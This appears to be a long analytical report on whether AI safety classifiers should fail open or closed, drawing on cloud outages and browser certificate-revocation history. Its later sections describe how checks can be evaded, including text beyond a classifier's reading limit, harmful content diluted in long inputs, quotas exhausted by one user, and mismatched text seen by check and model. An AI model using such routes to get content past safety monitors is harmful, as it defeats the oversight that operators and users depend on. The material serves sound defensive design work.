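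The simplest remedy for overload is spare capacity. In the queue model above, adding a second server would reduce each server's load from 90% to 45% and the share of late requests from 40% to about 0.6%, but the operator would pay for servers that are idle more than half the time. If the checks and the main model share a provider, giving the checks a separate quota has a similar effect. Neither measure helps when the checks fail because of an expired key or a broken release.

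### One check or several at GOV.UK Chat

Few organizations publish their reasoning on this. *Output guardrails*, the design record for the British government's chatbot, is an exception. It lists transparency and flexibility as advantages of making a separate call for each test, and rate limits, delay, token use and cost as disadvantages. For a single call covering all the tests, the disadvantages it lists are less transparency and the risk that a complicated prompt will fail.

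The single call did well on accuracy in the team's tests, and a deadline for a live pilot also mattered. The team worried about blocking too many good answers and, because the pilot was closed to the public, accepted that some inappropriate messages might get through. The record covers what users should see when an answer fails the check, but not what should happen when the check itself fails.

Whether a team runs its tests in one call or in separate calls affects how many tests an answer misses when calls are late. Suppose the team had five tests and each call had a 1% chance of being late. With a single call, 1% of answers would get no tests at all. With five separate calls, about 4.9% of answers would miss at least one test, but almost none would miss all five. The average number of missed tests is the same. Separate calls look better if the tests overlap, so that one can catch what another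 missed, but they use up a rate limit five times as fast.

### A longer limit costs less than it seems

The case for short timeouts is fairly weak for text chat, because a longer limit delays only the late requests. If 1% of verdicts take more than 100 ms, raising the limit from 100 ms to one second adds at most 9 ms to the average response. Most of the classifiers in the table could have a limit several times their p99 and still fit inside a two-second promise. Longer limits are harder to justify for voice assistants, where tianpan.co gives 200 ms as a target for the whole response. The argument for longer limits also fails in an overload, when waiting requests hold memory and connections until the caller runs out of them.

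Checks that need less computation also help. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* puts the extra time at about 4 ms. A probe that runs inside the model's server also has no separate queue or network connection that could fail.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers use probes and pass only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to a larger model. They report fewer errors than with the larger model alone, using roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini, though the researchers found that probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones. Anthropic's earlier classifiers increased computation by 23%. *Constitutional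 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that combines probes with a second stage and uses a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier reading everything.

A single time limit can cause problems in a two-stage design, because suspicious requests go through both stages and take longer. In one of Anthropic's designs, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If an operator set the limit at the 99th-percentile response time for all traffic, and the slowest 1% all came from that group, one in ten flagged exchanges would time out. A service that failed open would then release them even though the first stage had flagged them. The operator could avoid this by blocking flagged exchanges until the second stage returns a result.

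A tight time limit can also weaken screening even when every call finishes on time. Uber deployed a model that missed 15% of a general set of attacks, although another model it tested missed 7%. That other model had a median response time of 150 ms, over the 100 ms target, and blocked slightly more harmless requests.

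## What does failing closed cost in availability?

When a service fails closed, an outage of its safety check becomes an outage of the service. The service can answer only while the model and the check are both working, so if they fail independently, their availabilities multiply. If each is up 99.9% of the time, the service is up 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, of the time. Over a 30-day month, that is roughly 86 minutes of downtime, compared with 43 for the model alone.

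Each further check adds about 43 minutes of downtime a month. If every request needs an input check, an output check and a tool check, all separate services with 99.9% uptime, the assistant is available 99.6% of the time and down for nearly three hours a month. If it fails open instead, it keeps the model's 99.9% availability, but at least one check is missing for about two hours a month.

Slow checks can cause a fail-closed service to refuse more requests than outages do. If the service sets its time limit at the check's p99 latency, it refuses 1% of requests even when nothing is broken. Over a 30-day month with steady traffic, that is as many refusals as 7 hours and 12 minutes of downtime would cause, ten times the 43 minutes that 99.9% availability allows.

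The 86-minute figure is close to the worst case, in which the check and the model are never down at the same time. If the check goes down only when the model does, failing closed adds no downtime, because there is no reply to block. Buying both from one provider makes some overlap likely. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, lists OpenAI's main model interfaces and its moderation endpoint among the services hit by one incident in March 2026. Common-cause failures usually weaken safeguards, but this kind reduces the downtime that failing closed adds.

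### Uptime figures for AI services

Whether an extra 43 minutes matters depends on how reliable the model is, and published figures vary a lot. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% uptime for its programming interfaces (APIs) from December 2025 to March 2026. On August 26, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% for the Claude API over the previous 90 days. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives the Claude figure as about 99.05% in late April and calls that substandard for enterprise use. Microsoft contractually promises 99.9% for Azure OpenAI, according to *Azure OpenAI SLA and support*, a guide by the consultancy Redress Compliance.

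| Service | Uptime | Downtime in 30 days | With a fail-closed check that is up 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4 min | 48 min |
| Azure OpenAI, promised minimum | 99.9% | 43 min | 1 h 26 min |
| Claude API, 90 days to late August 2026 | 99.46% | 3 h 53 min | 4 h 36 min |
| Claude API, 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 6 h 50 min | 7 h 33 min |

The check lengthens downtime by less than a fifth for an assistant built on the Claude API, but makes it eleven times as long for one built on OpenAI's. The comparison between companies is rough, since they may count partial outages differently, and OpenAI warns that its figures are averages over all models and customer tiers.

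The 99.9% availability for the check is an assumption, and real checks can do worse. IsDown's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) records 1.3 hours of errors and timeouts at OpenAI's moderation endpoint in April 2026. The problem ended after OpenAI added capacity. If every call had failed during those 1.3 hours, which is unlikely, the endpoint's availability for the month would have been at most 99.82%. An assistant that failed closed when its moderation calls failed would have refused messages its model could have answered.

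If a model and a fail-closed check are each available only 99.9% of the time, an operator can't keep a promise of 99.9% availability to its customers in an average month. The model and the check would each need about 99.95%.

Contracts can also give the provider a small reason to fail open. Microsoft credits customers with 10% of the month's Azure OpenAI charge if uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% if it falls below 99%. But according to Redress Compliance, the agreement makes no commitment about how responsive the content filter will be. The customer has no claim when the filter breaks and Azure sends replies unfiltered, but Microsoft could owe credits if Azure returned errors instead. The sums are small, and there is no sign that they influenced the design.

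Monthly averages also don't show whether failures are scattered or concentrated in an outage. A user can try again when one request in a thousand fails at random, but trying again doesn't help in an outage, when everyone loses the service at once. This happened in three large outages in 2025, each after a fault in software that decides which requests to let through.

### Google Cloud's quota check, June 12, 2025

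Calls to Google Cloud's APIs depend on Service Control, a program that checks that the caller has permission and is within quota. Google's full incident report, which the customer Ventrata reposted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to code for new quota checks that Google had added two weeks earlier. The code could not handle missing data. Google had rolled it out region by region, but the rollout never tested the code because no policy used it yet.

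At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields went into the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control crashed when it tried to read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again. Because it couldn't approve requests, customers with valid accounts and plenty of quota got 503 errors ("service unavailable").

In its first short report, Google (2025) said the outage lasted three hours. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40. But in some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. The affected products included the Vertex Gemini API, which companies use to reach Google's Gemini models, and the chatbot builder Dialogflow. Google's public status page was also down, so its first notice came about an hour late.

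To end the outage, Google bypassed the quota check, in effect failing open by hand. It then promised to split Service Control into modules so that it "fails open" and still serves requests when one check breaks. It also promised to spread data changes gradually, leaving time to catch mistakes.

### Cloudflare's bot scores, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare's network sits in front of many websites, blocking attacks and passing on ordinary requests. Its Bot Management system includes a machine-learning classifier that scores how likely each request is to come from a program. This classifier works much like a safety classifier.

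The classifier depends on a file of features, the traits it checks. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, the code didn't handle the error, and the program that routes traffic crashed.

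Errors lasted from 11:28 to 14:30 UTC, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes. At first the database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack.

The bad file affected Cloudflare's products differently. On the newer version of the routing software, visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. Access, Cloudflare's login gate for companies' internal applications, failed closed for most people trying to log in, though existing sessions continued. The email filter lost a data source and kept delivering mail, but detected spam less accurately. Most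 customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare bot check that was down.

Prince announced more switches for turning features off, stricter validation of Cloudflare's own configuration files and a review of how each module fails. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) said that when the bot module failed, "we should not have dropped traffic by default".

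### Cloudflare's firewall rules, December 5, 2025

The second Cloudflare outage came 17 days after the first, before the company had finished its repairs. Its engineers were trying to protect customers from a critical vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. They increased the amount of each request that the firewall could read, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off.

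That change reached the whole network within seconds. The older routing software skipped the test rules, as intended, but then looked for their results, found nothing and raised an error. Nearly every request to sites that used this software and had Cloudflare's managed firewall rules turned on failed with a 500 error ("internal server error"). Those sites accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served. Engineers reversed the change, and the outage ended after about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's reports on the two outages don't name any AI services that lost traffic.

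This time Cloudflare explicitly promised to replace its "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" with "Fail-Open" error handling. If a configuration file is corrupt or out of range, the software should log the error and either use a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Cloudflare said some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

### The reliability engineers' case

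The checks at Google and Cloudflare failed closed because programmers had not written error handlers for a blank field, an oversized file or a missing result. Nobody had weighed the risks and decided that a broken quota check or bot score should stop all traffic. A careless error handler can also cause the opposite accident, making a safety check fail open.

Failing closed also did more harm than it prevented. If Service Control had let requests through, some customers might have exceeded their quotas for a few hours, and Google could have billed them or cut them back afterwards. Without bot scores, some websites would have had more unwanted bot traffic for a morning. Instead, people with no connection to either problem lost service. Ventrata, which sells through web checkouts that depended on Google Cloud, warned during the June outage that some orders and payments might not go through.

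Failing closed did not keep everything secure. Google's list of affected products includes its tools for managing access and finding security problems, and some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. At Cloudflare, security systems prolonged both outages by keeping staff from the tools they needed for repairs, according to *Code Orange*.

Customers who used more protection sometimes fared worse. In December, sites without the managed firewall rules stayed up. In November, among customers on the older software, only those who acted on bot scores turned real visitors away. A customer could reasonably conclude that the protection was a bigger risk than the attacks and switch it off permanently. That would leave far more traffic unscreened than failing open for three hours.

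### How much of this applies to safety checks

Quotas and bot scores mostly guard against costs and nuisances that a company can fix later, but some safety checks guard against harm it can't undo, such as a deleted database or a usable recipe for a weapon. Google's Service Control checks permissions as well as quotas, and failing open on permissions could let strangers into customers' data. Splitting it into modules would let Google fail open on quotas and closed on permissions, though the incident report does not specify which checks will fail open.

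Cloudflare's firewall is closer to a safety check, since it detects and blocks malicious content. Letting all traffic through unfiltered on December 5 would have exposed websites to attack in the same week that the React vulnerability became public. Customers would disagree about whether 25 minutes of downtime is better than that exposure, so it makes sense to let them choose.

In at least two of the outages, the software had an alternative to blocking everything or letting everything through. In December, only the test rules were missing, and the verdicts of the real rules were probably still usable. In November, an older feature file still worked, and engineers ended the outage by restoring it. Cloudflare later made it a rule to keep using the last good file, which is called failing stale. The outages are therefore better evidence for careful error handling and gradual rollouts than for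 failing open.

A later outage at Google is a closer test, because the component that broke was an AI safety filter. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted the filtering service that supports all Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reported increased errors for every Gemini model on Vertex for an hour and 58 minutes, at the global endpoint and in US regions. That is nearly three times the 43 minutes a 99.9% target allows in a month. The outage also affected Google's chatbot builder and its own customer-support agent. Customers who pay by use mostly got 429 errors, which normally mean the caller has sent too many requests or used up a quota. Some developers may therefore have looked for the fault in their own code. According to Redress Compliance, Microsoft's uptime measure counts a service that returns 429 errors as available.

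Google responded by requiring validation steps for rollouts and monitoring critical dependencies more closely. Its remedies do not include failing open, although eight months earlier it had promised to make Service Control fail open. Google may consider a content filter too important to skip, but the omission is weak evidence of that, because it is unclear from the report whether the filter blocks requests by design or whether they piled up behind it.

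Under Microsoft's documented rule, the same fault at Azure would have produced unfiltered replies instead of errors. A complete filter outage of that length would leave about 820,000 requests refused or unscreened at a service that receives 10 million requests a day, spread evenly.

The number of people who lose service also differs. If a shop's own safety check fails closed, the shop temporarily loses its assistant and its customers may have to phone. A failure in Google's filter can disrupt every company that builds on Gemini. The reliability case for failing open is therefore strongest for large providers. But they can't know how much harm an unscreened reply could do in each customer's product, so they have good reason to offer a setting like the one Cloudflare had in mind.

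## What did browsers learn from certificate checks that failed open?

Web browsers had been letting their check of whether a website's certificate was still valid fail open for well over a decade when Cloudflare promised in 2025 to make more of its own checks fail open. Engineers argued in public for years about whether the browser check was worth having if it failed open.

### How a browser asked about a certificate

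A certificate is a digital document that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA), an organization that browsers trust, issues and signs it. When a browser connects to a bank over HTTPS, the bank's server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, which lets the browser verify that it has not reached an impostor.

In the early 2010s, a certificate could remain valid for years. If a thief copied its private key, or the certificate authority (CA) had issued it to the wrong person, the CA would revoke it before it expired. In April 2014, the Heartbleed bug let attackers steal private keys from many web servers, and CAs revoked more than 80,000 certificates within a week, according to *Certificate revocation* (Mutton, 2014), an article for the internet-security company Netcraft.

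Revoking a certificate does not change it, so a thief's copy still looks valid and the browser has to learn of the revocation some other way. Certificate authorities (CAs) publish signed lists of revoked certificates, but downloading a list during a connection takes too long. A list reproduced in APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) has 1,562 entries, and a browser needs the status of only one certificate. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA's server, which returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

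If a certificate check gets no reply, the browser can fail open and accept the certificate (called "soft-fail") or fail closed and reject it ("hard-fail"). By 2014 every major browser soft-failed by default. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* describes a version of Firefox that waited two seconds for a reply to an ordinary check and accepted the certificate if none came. Users could change a setting to make it wait ten seconds and then refuse to connect.

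That version blocked the connection and showed an error page if the CA's server replied "unknown" or asked the browser to try later, but it allowed the connection if the server didn't reply. An attacker on the network can easily prevent a reply.

### Why browsers chose soft-fail

The certificate authorities' servers were slow. Google Chrome engineer Adam Langley put the median time for a successful check at about 300 ms and the mean at nearly a second in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on the ImperialViolet blog. A mean about three times the median implies that some checks took many seconds.

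The checks were also unreliable. The widely repeated figure that 15% of them time out comes from *Improving Revocation* (2015), a post on Mozilla's security blog, which also reports that successful checks took about 350 ms. At a 15% timeout rate, a browser that hard-failed would have blocked about one in seven of the connections it checked.

The servers later improved. In *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, Zhu, Amann and Heidemann monitored traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2015. They found a median response time of about 20 ms, because content delivery networks with servers near users now answered 94% of the queries. In 2018, for *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, Chung, Lok and colleagues sent hourly requests to 536 OCSP servers from six cities and regions. They report an average failure rate of 1.7%, although their figures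 for individual locations range from 2.2% in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo. Both teams measured from well-connected networks, so people on phones or hotel Wi-Fi probably had more failures.

Even a failure rate of a few percent is high for a hard-fail check, and the failures were clustered. During a two-hour outage at the CA Comodo in April 2018, checks for about 163,000 popular domains failed from three of the six locations. Some servers returned responses that browsers couldn't use, such as an empty reply, the single character "0" or a page of JavaScript.

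Wi-Fi login pages were a harder obstacle. A hotel network often blocks everything except its own login page until the guest has signed in or paid. That page usually has a certificate, but the guest's browser can't reach the CA's server to check it, so a hard-failing browser would refuse to show the page the guest needs to get online.

Browser makers also feared that a CA's server would become a single point of failure. If every browser hard-failed, an attacker could take down thousands of websites by flooding one CA's server with traffic. The CAs would have had to pay for defenses against such attacks, and Langley doubted they could afford them.

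### Langley's argument against soft-fail

Langley accepted that soft-fail was the only practical choice, and concluded that browsers should stop checking whether certificates had been revoked. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives the full reasoning. It begins with the point that someone who steals a website's key must also get between the victim and the real website, because otherwise the victim's browser will never see the stolen certificate.

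Most attackers who can exploit a revoked certificate are near the victim, for example running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or working inside an internet provider. They can intercept all of the victim's traffic, including the browser's request to the certificate authority to check whether the certificate has been revoked. If they drop that request, the browser times out and accepts the certificate. A government that controls the cables into a country can do the same to everyone in it.

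Other attackers are near the website, or have tricked a domain registrar into pointing the site's name at their server. They cannot block the browser's revocation query to the CA, but they can get around it with an old reply or a new certificate. OCSP replies stay valid for days, and a server may attach a saved reply to its certificate, so the attacker can attach a "good" reply from before the revocation. Site owners usually notice a hijacking before such a reply expires. The attacker can also get new certificates, because CAs check who owns a domain by sending an email or looking for a special page on the site, which the attacker now controls. If the owner gets one certificate revoked, the attacker can request another from a different CA.

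Langley compared the soft-fail check to a "seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Its failure rate over all connections might be 1% or 15%, but that is almost no guide to its failure rate in an attack, which could be close to 100%. The check also slowed ordinary browsing and revealed to the CA which sites people were visiting.

Langley made an exception for signed software, where he thought soft-fail checks were worth having. An attacker can email a victim a malicious program signed with a stolen key without controlling the victim's network. The check will therefore probably go through, and blocking it would require a second, much harder attack.

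### The case for a check that usually works

Many CAs disagreed. They made their case in 2017 on the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set rules for certificates. Kirk Hall of Entrust, a CA, argued in *Draft Ballot 185* (2017) that if checks worked 85% of the time, browsers would protect 85% of the people visiting a bad site. He added that nobody refuses to build a highway guardrail because it won't stop every accident. A month later, in *Certificate lifetimes* (2017), he made the same argument with a figure of 90% and said that no one was asking for hard-fail.

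Gervase Markham of Mozilla replied with Langley's comparison of a fail-open check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Alden (2017) of Comodo answered in *Certificate lifetimes* that the check's value depends on where the attacker is. An attacker in the same coffee shop as the victim can block the check, but one in the website's data center cannot interfere with the victim's connection to the certificate authority (CA). Sleevi (2017) replied for Google, also in *Certificate lifetimes*, that CAs could be relaxed about checking because they did not directly bear the burden it put on users.

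Netcraft had already described cases with no attacker on the network. A CA might revoke a certificate for a deceptive name such as paypol.com, or for a domain that has changed hands. Nobody is blocking the revocation check in these cases, so soft-fail would probably work.

Hall's percentages don't support his conclusion, because they describe all connections, and nearly all of those are to honest websites. Suppose 1,000 people are shown a revoked certificate, 900 of them by an attacker who controls their network and blocks the check, and 100 by other means. If 90% of the unblocked checks get an answer, the browser warns 90 people, or 9% of the victims, rather than 900. That share depends much more on how many victims are on a network the attacker controls than on how reliable the servers are.

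Still, Langley's "completely useless" goes too far, since 9% is more than nothing. Alden's data-center attacker can get around the check, but it takes extra work. The CAs needed to show that such cases were common enough to justify a delay for everyone, and they gave no count of attacks in the exchanges with Markham and Sleevi. Good counts may not exist. Ristić (2025) remarks in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, a history of the protocol, that people rarely hear of attacks with stolen certificates.

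The records of one large attack don't fit either side's account very well. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch CA DigiNotar created a false certificate for Google's domains, and somebody used it to intercept traffic in Iran. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, found that DigiNotar had received OCSP requests about this certificate from around 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, so the attackers evidently let many checks through.

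The attackers did not need to block the revocation checks. DigiNotar did not revoke the fraudulent certificate until August 29, more than three weeks after the OCSP requests began to surge, and its systems had no record of issuing it. OCSP servers normally answered "good" for serial numbers they had no record of, so the check failed open on the CA's side too. On September 1, DigiNotar set its server to answer "revoked" for unknown numbers. Although the checks had not protected anyone, investigators learned the scale of the attack from their logs.

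### Lists on the user's own computer

Chrome stopped making most OCSP checks in 2012. Google instead began compiling a daily list of important revocations, called a CRLSet, and sending it to browsers through Chrome's update system. An attacker can block these updates, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas with OCSP the attacker has to block the check only during the attack.

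CRLSets were never complete. ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) estimated that a list of the 4.2 million revocations then easy to find would take up 39 megabytes, and that within five years it might grow to 35 million revocations and about 300 megabytes. Langley doubted that such a list was a good use of people's phones.

Mozilla eventually solved the size problem with CRLite, which covers every revoked certificate in the public logs of issued certificates. A compact filter flags all the revoked certificates, but also a few good ones by mistake. Because the logs show which certificates exist, Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and correct them with a second filter. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day on average. Recent CRLSets are twice that size and cover about 1% of revocations. It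 helped that Langley's forecast was wrong, since Mozilla counts only about four million revocations in total.

Desktop Firefox has used CRLite to check for revoked certificates since version 137. As CRLite's share of these checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 ms. In August 2025, Firefox 142 stopped making OCSP checks for ordinary certificates.

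Browsers' revocation data became little or no staler when they stopped making live OCSP checks. Ristić found that OCSP responses from several popular CAs were valid for about seven days, so a "live" answer could be older than Firefox's stored list.

### Certificates that expire before anyone needs to revoke them

A browser hardly needs to check whether a certificate has been revoked if the certificate lasts only a few days, as Langley suggested in 2014. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit CA, made certificates valid for 160 hours generally available (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). A stolen key for one of these certificates is useful for less than a week, compared with up to 90 days for the CA's standard certificates. Firefox skips revocation checks for any certificate valid for less than ten days.

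Short-lived certificates fail closed, since browsers reject a site that has not renewed its certificate in time. But the site's software has days to retry a failed renewal, while a browser had about two seconds to complete an OCSP check. Let's Encrypt still has no plan to make short-lived certificates the default, because many sites have not automated their renewals. It will reduce the lifetime of its standard certificates to 45 days over the next few years.

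### Few websites chose hard-fail

Browser makers also tried letting each website opt in to hard-fail. A site can fetch its own OCSP reply in advance and attach it to the certificate, which is called stapling. Must-Staple, a certificate extension standardized in 2015, signaled that browsers should reject the certificate if the reply was missing. This allowed hard-fail without a live call by the browser.

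Few sites adopted the OCSP Must-Staple extension. In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found it on 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, or roughly 0.03%. Firefox was the only major browser that supported it, and Apache and Nginx, the two popular web servers they tested, did not handle stapling properly. A site that opted in risked going offline because of a bug in its own server, while most of its visitors got no extra protection. Aas (2024), in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, gave the poor browser and server support as background when Let's Encrypt dropped the extension.

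Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. Earlier that year, the service was handling about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the closure, followed by keeping the CA's systems simple.

| Method | Where the browser gets its answer | Age of the answer | If there is no fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSP with soft-fail | the CA's server | up to about a week | accepts the certificate |
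| OCSP with hard-fail | the CA's server | up to about a week | rejects it |
| Must-Staple | a reply attached by the website | up to about a week | rejects it |
| CRLSets | a stored list of important revocations | about a day, plus the CA's own delay | uses the last list |
| CRLite | a stored list of all logged revocations | about 12 hours, plus the CA's own delay | uses the last list |
| Short-lived certificate | the expiry date | – | no question to ask |

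### How far the comparison with AI checks goes

Browser makers removed the live network call from certificate checks without ever settling whether the checks should fail open or closed. A slow or unreachable server no longer forced the browser to choose while a user waited. An AI operator can do the same for any check that only looks something up. It can store lists of forbidden web addresses, banned tools or known malicious files on the assistant's own servers, and if an update fails, the software can use the previous copy.

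CRLite works because certificates exist before anyone connects, and public logs list them. Most safety classifiers have to classify each new text when it appears, because nobody can list in advance what users will type or what a model will write. Running a classifier locally removes the network call, but the classifier can still crash or fall behind.

Google's Safe Browsing warns Chrome users about dangerous websites. Chrome used to check sites against a stored list that it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. By 2024, most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, so the list could miss them. *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) announced a return to live checks. If a live check fails, Chrome falls back on the stored list, which still catches older threats. This is safer than accepting every site, and AI operators could do the same by falling back on a simpler local check.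 However, Safe Browsing only catches addresses that Google has already found to be unsafe.

Langley's argument also applies less directly to AI assistants, because it depends on the attacker controlling the network that the check uses. Someone who types a harmful request into a chatbot usually doesn't control the connection between the chatbot and its classifier. They are more like someone emailing malicious software, the case in which Langley thought a soft-fail check was worthwhile. A fail-open AI check is therefore probably more useful than a browser's OCSP check was, unless users can make it fail by other means, such as overloading it.

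The history of Must-Staple suggests that few people will switch on a fail-closed mode, such as those in OpenAI's Guardrails library and Claude Code's hooks, if the check is unreliable and they bear the consequences of each failure. But Must-Staple needed CAs, browser makers and web server developers to cooperate, while an AI operator often controls both the assistant and its checks. Ristić expects that OCSP may survive in private networks of that kind, where one organization runs both ends and can require a response.

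## What changes when someone can cause the check to fail?

Chatbot users choose the length, format and number of their messages, all of which can affect whether the classifier returns a usable verdict. They usually can't cut the link to the classifier, whereas the attackers Langley described could block a browser's certificate check.

A low failure rate is less reassuring when someone can cause the failures. If a fail-open service's classifier already misses 15% of violations, random failures on 1% of requests make little difference. But if the people sending the violations could make the check fail on half of them, the service would let through 57.5% of violations. The overall failure rate might barely change, because these people send a tiny part of the traffic.

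### The check may read less than the model does

The Gemini model that Kramár and colleagues studied accepts prompts of up to about 1,040,000 tokens. According to Google Cloud, most filters in Model Armor, a commercial service for screening prompts and replies, process up to 65,536 tokens, which is about 6% of the Gemini model's limit. The small open classifier in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* processes up to 512 tokens.

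A limit on how much text a check reads is fairly harmless if the check reports when a text exceeds it. The fault is serious if the check reads only the beginning, finds nothing wrong and returns the same "allowed" that it would for a text it had read to the end. The software then has a verdict, so its rule for missing verdicts never applies, and a fail-closed service lets the text through just as a fail-open one does.

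Model Armor used to have a version of this fault. In June 2025, its prompt injection filter had a limit of 2,000 tokens, and Google Cloud warned that accuracy fell beyond the limit "but no error is returned". The *Model Armor release notes* record that Google Cloud fixed this the next month by raising the limit to 10,000 tokens and adding a separate result for longer texts. The limit rose to 65,536 in August 2026. If Model Armor finds nothing in a text over the limit, it now returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. An application that looks only for `MATCH_FOUND` will still treat the text as clean.

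Other services reveal the problem to callers in different ways. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a page on the preview version of a check for prompt attacks, the service returns an error for anything over 10,000 characters. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* describes two numbers a caller can compare, the characters guarded and the total.

Operators should also test the documented limit. In a Microsoft forum post, *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, J C (2025) reported that a preview check with a documented limit of 7,500 characters stopped detecting anything above 750 and returned no error. This is one user's unconfirmed report, but a similar test takes only a few minutes.

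### Web firewalls inspect only the start of a request

Web application firewalls have had this problem for longer. They hold the start of each request in memory and check that part for attacks, while the website's server receives the whole request.

On the day of its December 2025 outage, Cloudflare was introducing a 1 MB limit so that its firewall would read as much data as applications built with Next.js, a React-based framework, accept by default. It then returned the limit to 128 KB for enterprise customers and 8 KB for those on cheaper paid plans, who can ask for more. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) attributes this to "a surge in false positives", which blocked or disrupted legitimate traffic. Free customers kept the 1 MB limit because they had no such surge.

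AWS's firewall reads the first 8 KB of a request's body in front of some services, and 16 KB by default in front of others, which customers can raise to 64 KB. AWS has customers decide, for each rule, what happens to a larger request:

- "Continue" applies the rule to the part the firewall can read.
- "Match" treats the request as if it had broken the rule, so a blocking rule blocks it.
- "No match" treats it as if it had not, and moves on to the next rule.

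Customers who use the web console have to choose an option. For everyone else the default is "Continue", which in effect fails open for the unread part of a request. AWS recommends a stricter approach, which is to write explicit exceptions for the large requests a site needs and block the rest.

AWS charges extra to inspect request bodies over 16 KB, and Microsoft notes that a lower inspection limit can improve its firewall's performance.

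### Classifiers miss more in long texts

A classifier that accepts a long text may still miss harmful content in it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers on short harmful samples hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length rose from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful samples the classifiers caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. Their accuracy on harmless samples hardly changed.

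Most of the drop in detection came from diluting the harmful sample with harmless text. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when the sample was surrounded by harmless filler, but only from 85% to 68% when Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the sample.

Some classifiers also stopped returning verdicts. WildGuard's output was unreadable 40% of the time on 32,000-word inputs. Another classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, returned unreadable output for 88% of a set of long attack prompts from earlier research. Chen and colleagues count attacks that produced unreadable output as misses, which is right for a service that fails open. A service that failed closed would have blocked those attacks, but with WildGuard it would also have refused many harmless long documents.

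Probes can have the same weakness. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on short prompts, and it missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% of attacks in very long ones. A redesigned probe trained the same way missed 3% of the attacks in very long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

### One user can exhaust a shared check

Longer text takes more computation to check, and other users' messages may have to wait behind it. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that splits text over 10,000 characters instead of truncating it. The gateway checks the pieces one after another, with no limit on their number and no overall deadline. If each piece takes 100 ms, a message of a million characters takes ten seconds. The sample configuration allows three seconds per piece, so the same message could take up to five minutes. This design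 avoids the length problem but makes the check easier to overload.

A provider's quotas may not stop one user from causing the check to fail. Model Armor accepts 1,200 queries a minute per project by default, and Google Cloud counts requests from every application and IP address in the project toward that total. AWS's *Quotas* gives a limit of 1,500 calls a minute per account and region for one of its guardrail services, and warns that a sudden burst may be throttled even below that rate. Such quotas protect the provider's customers from one another, but one very busy user can still exhaust an operator's allowance for the whole assistant.

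If a circuit breaker counts errors from all users together, failures on one account can stop the checks for everyone.

### The check and the model may receive different text

Software between the user and the model assembles the conversation, extracts text from files and sometimes shortens the result. If the check gets its copy at a different stage from the model, or uses a different parser, it may correctly classify text that the model never sees.

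Sometimes a service's settings leave content unchecked. By default, the text moderation check in API7's gateway scans only users' messages. An agent that reads web pages receives them as tool results, which the check scans only if the developer changes a setting. Google Cloud says that until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if the application specified one language and the service detected another.

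The best remedy is to decode and assemble the input once, then give the same result to both the check and the model. This adds work before the model can start, and the operator has to refuse file formats that its own software can't decode.

### Who is affected when a check fails

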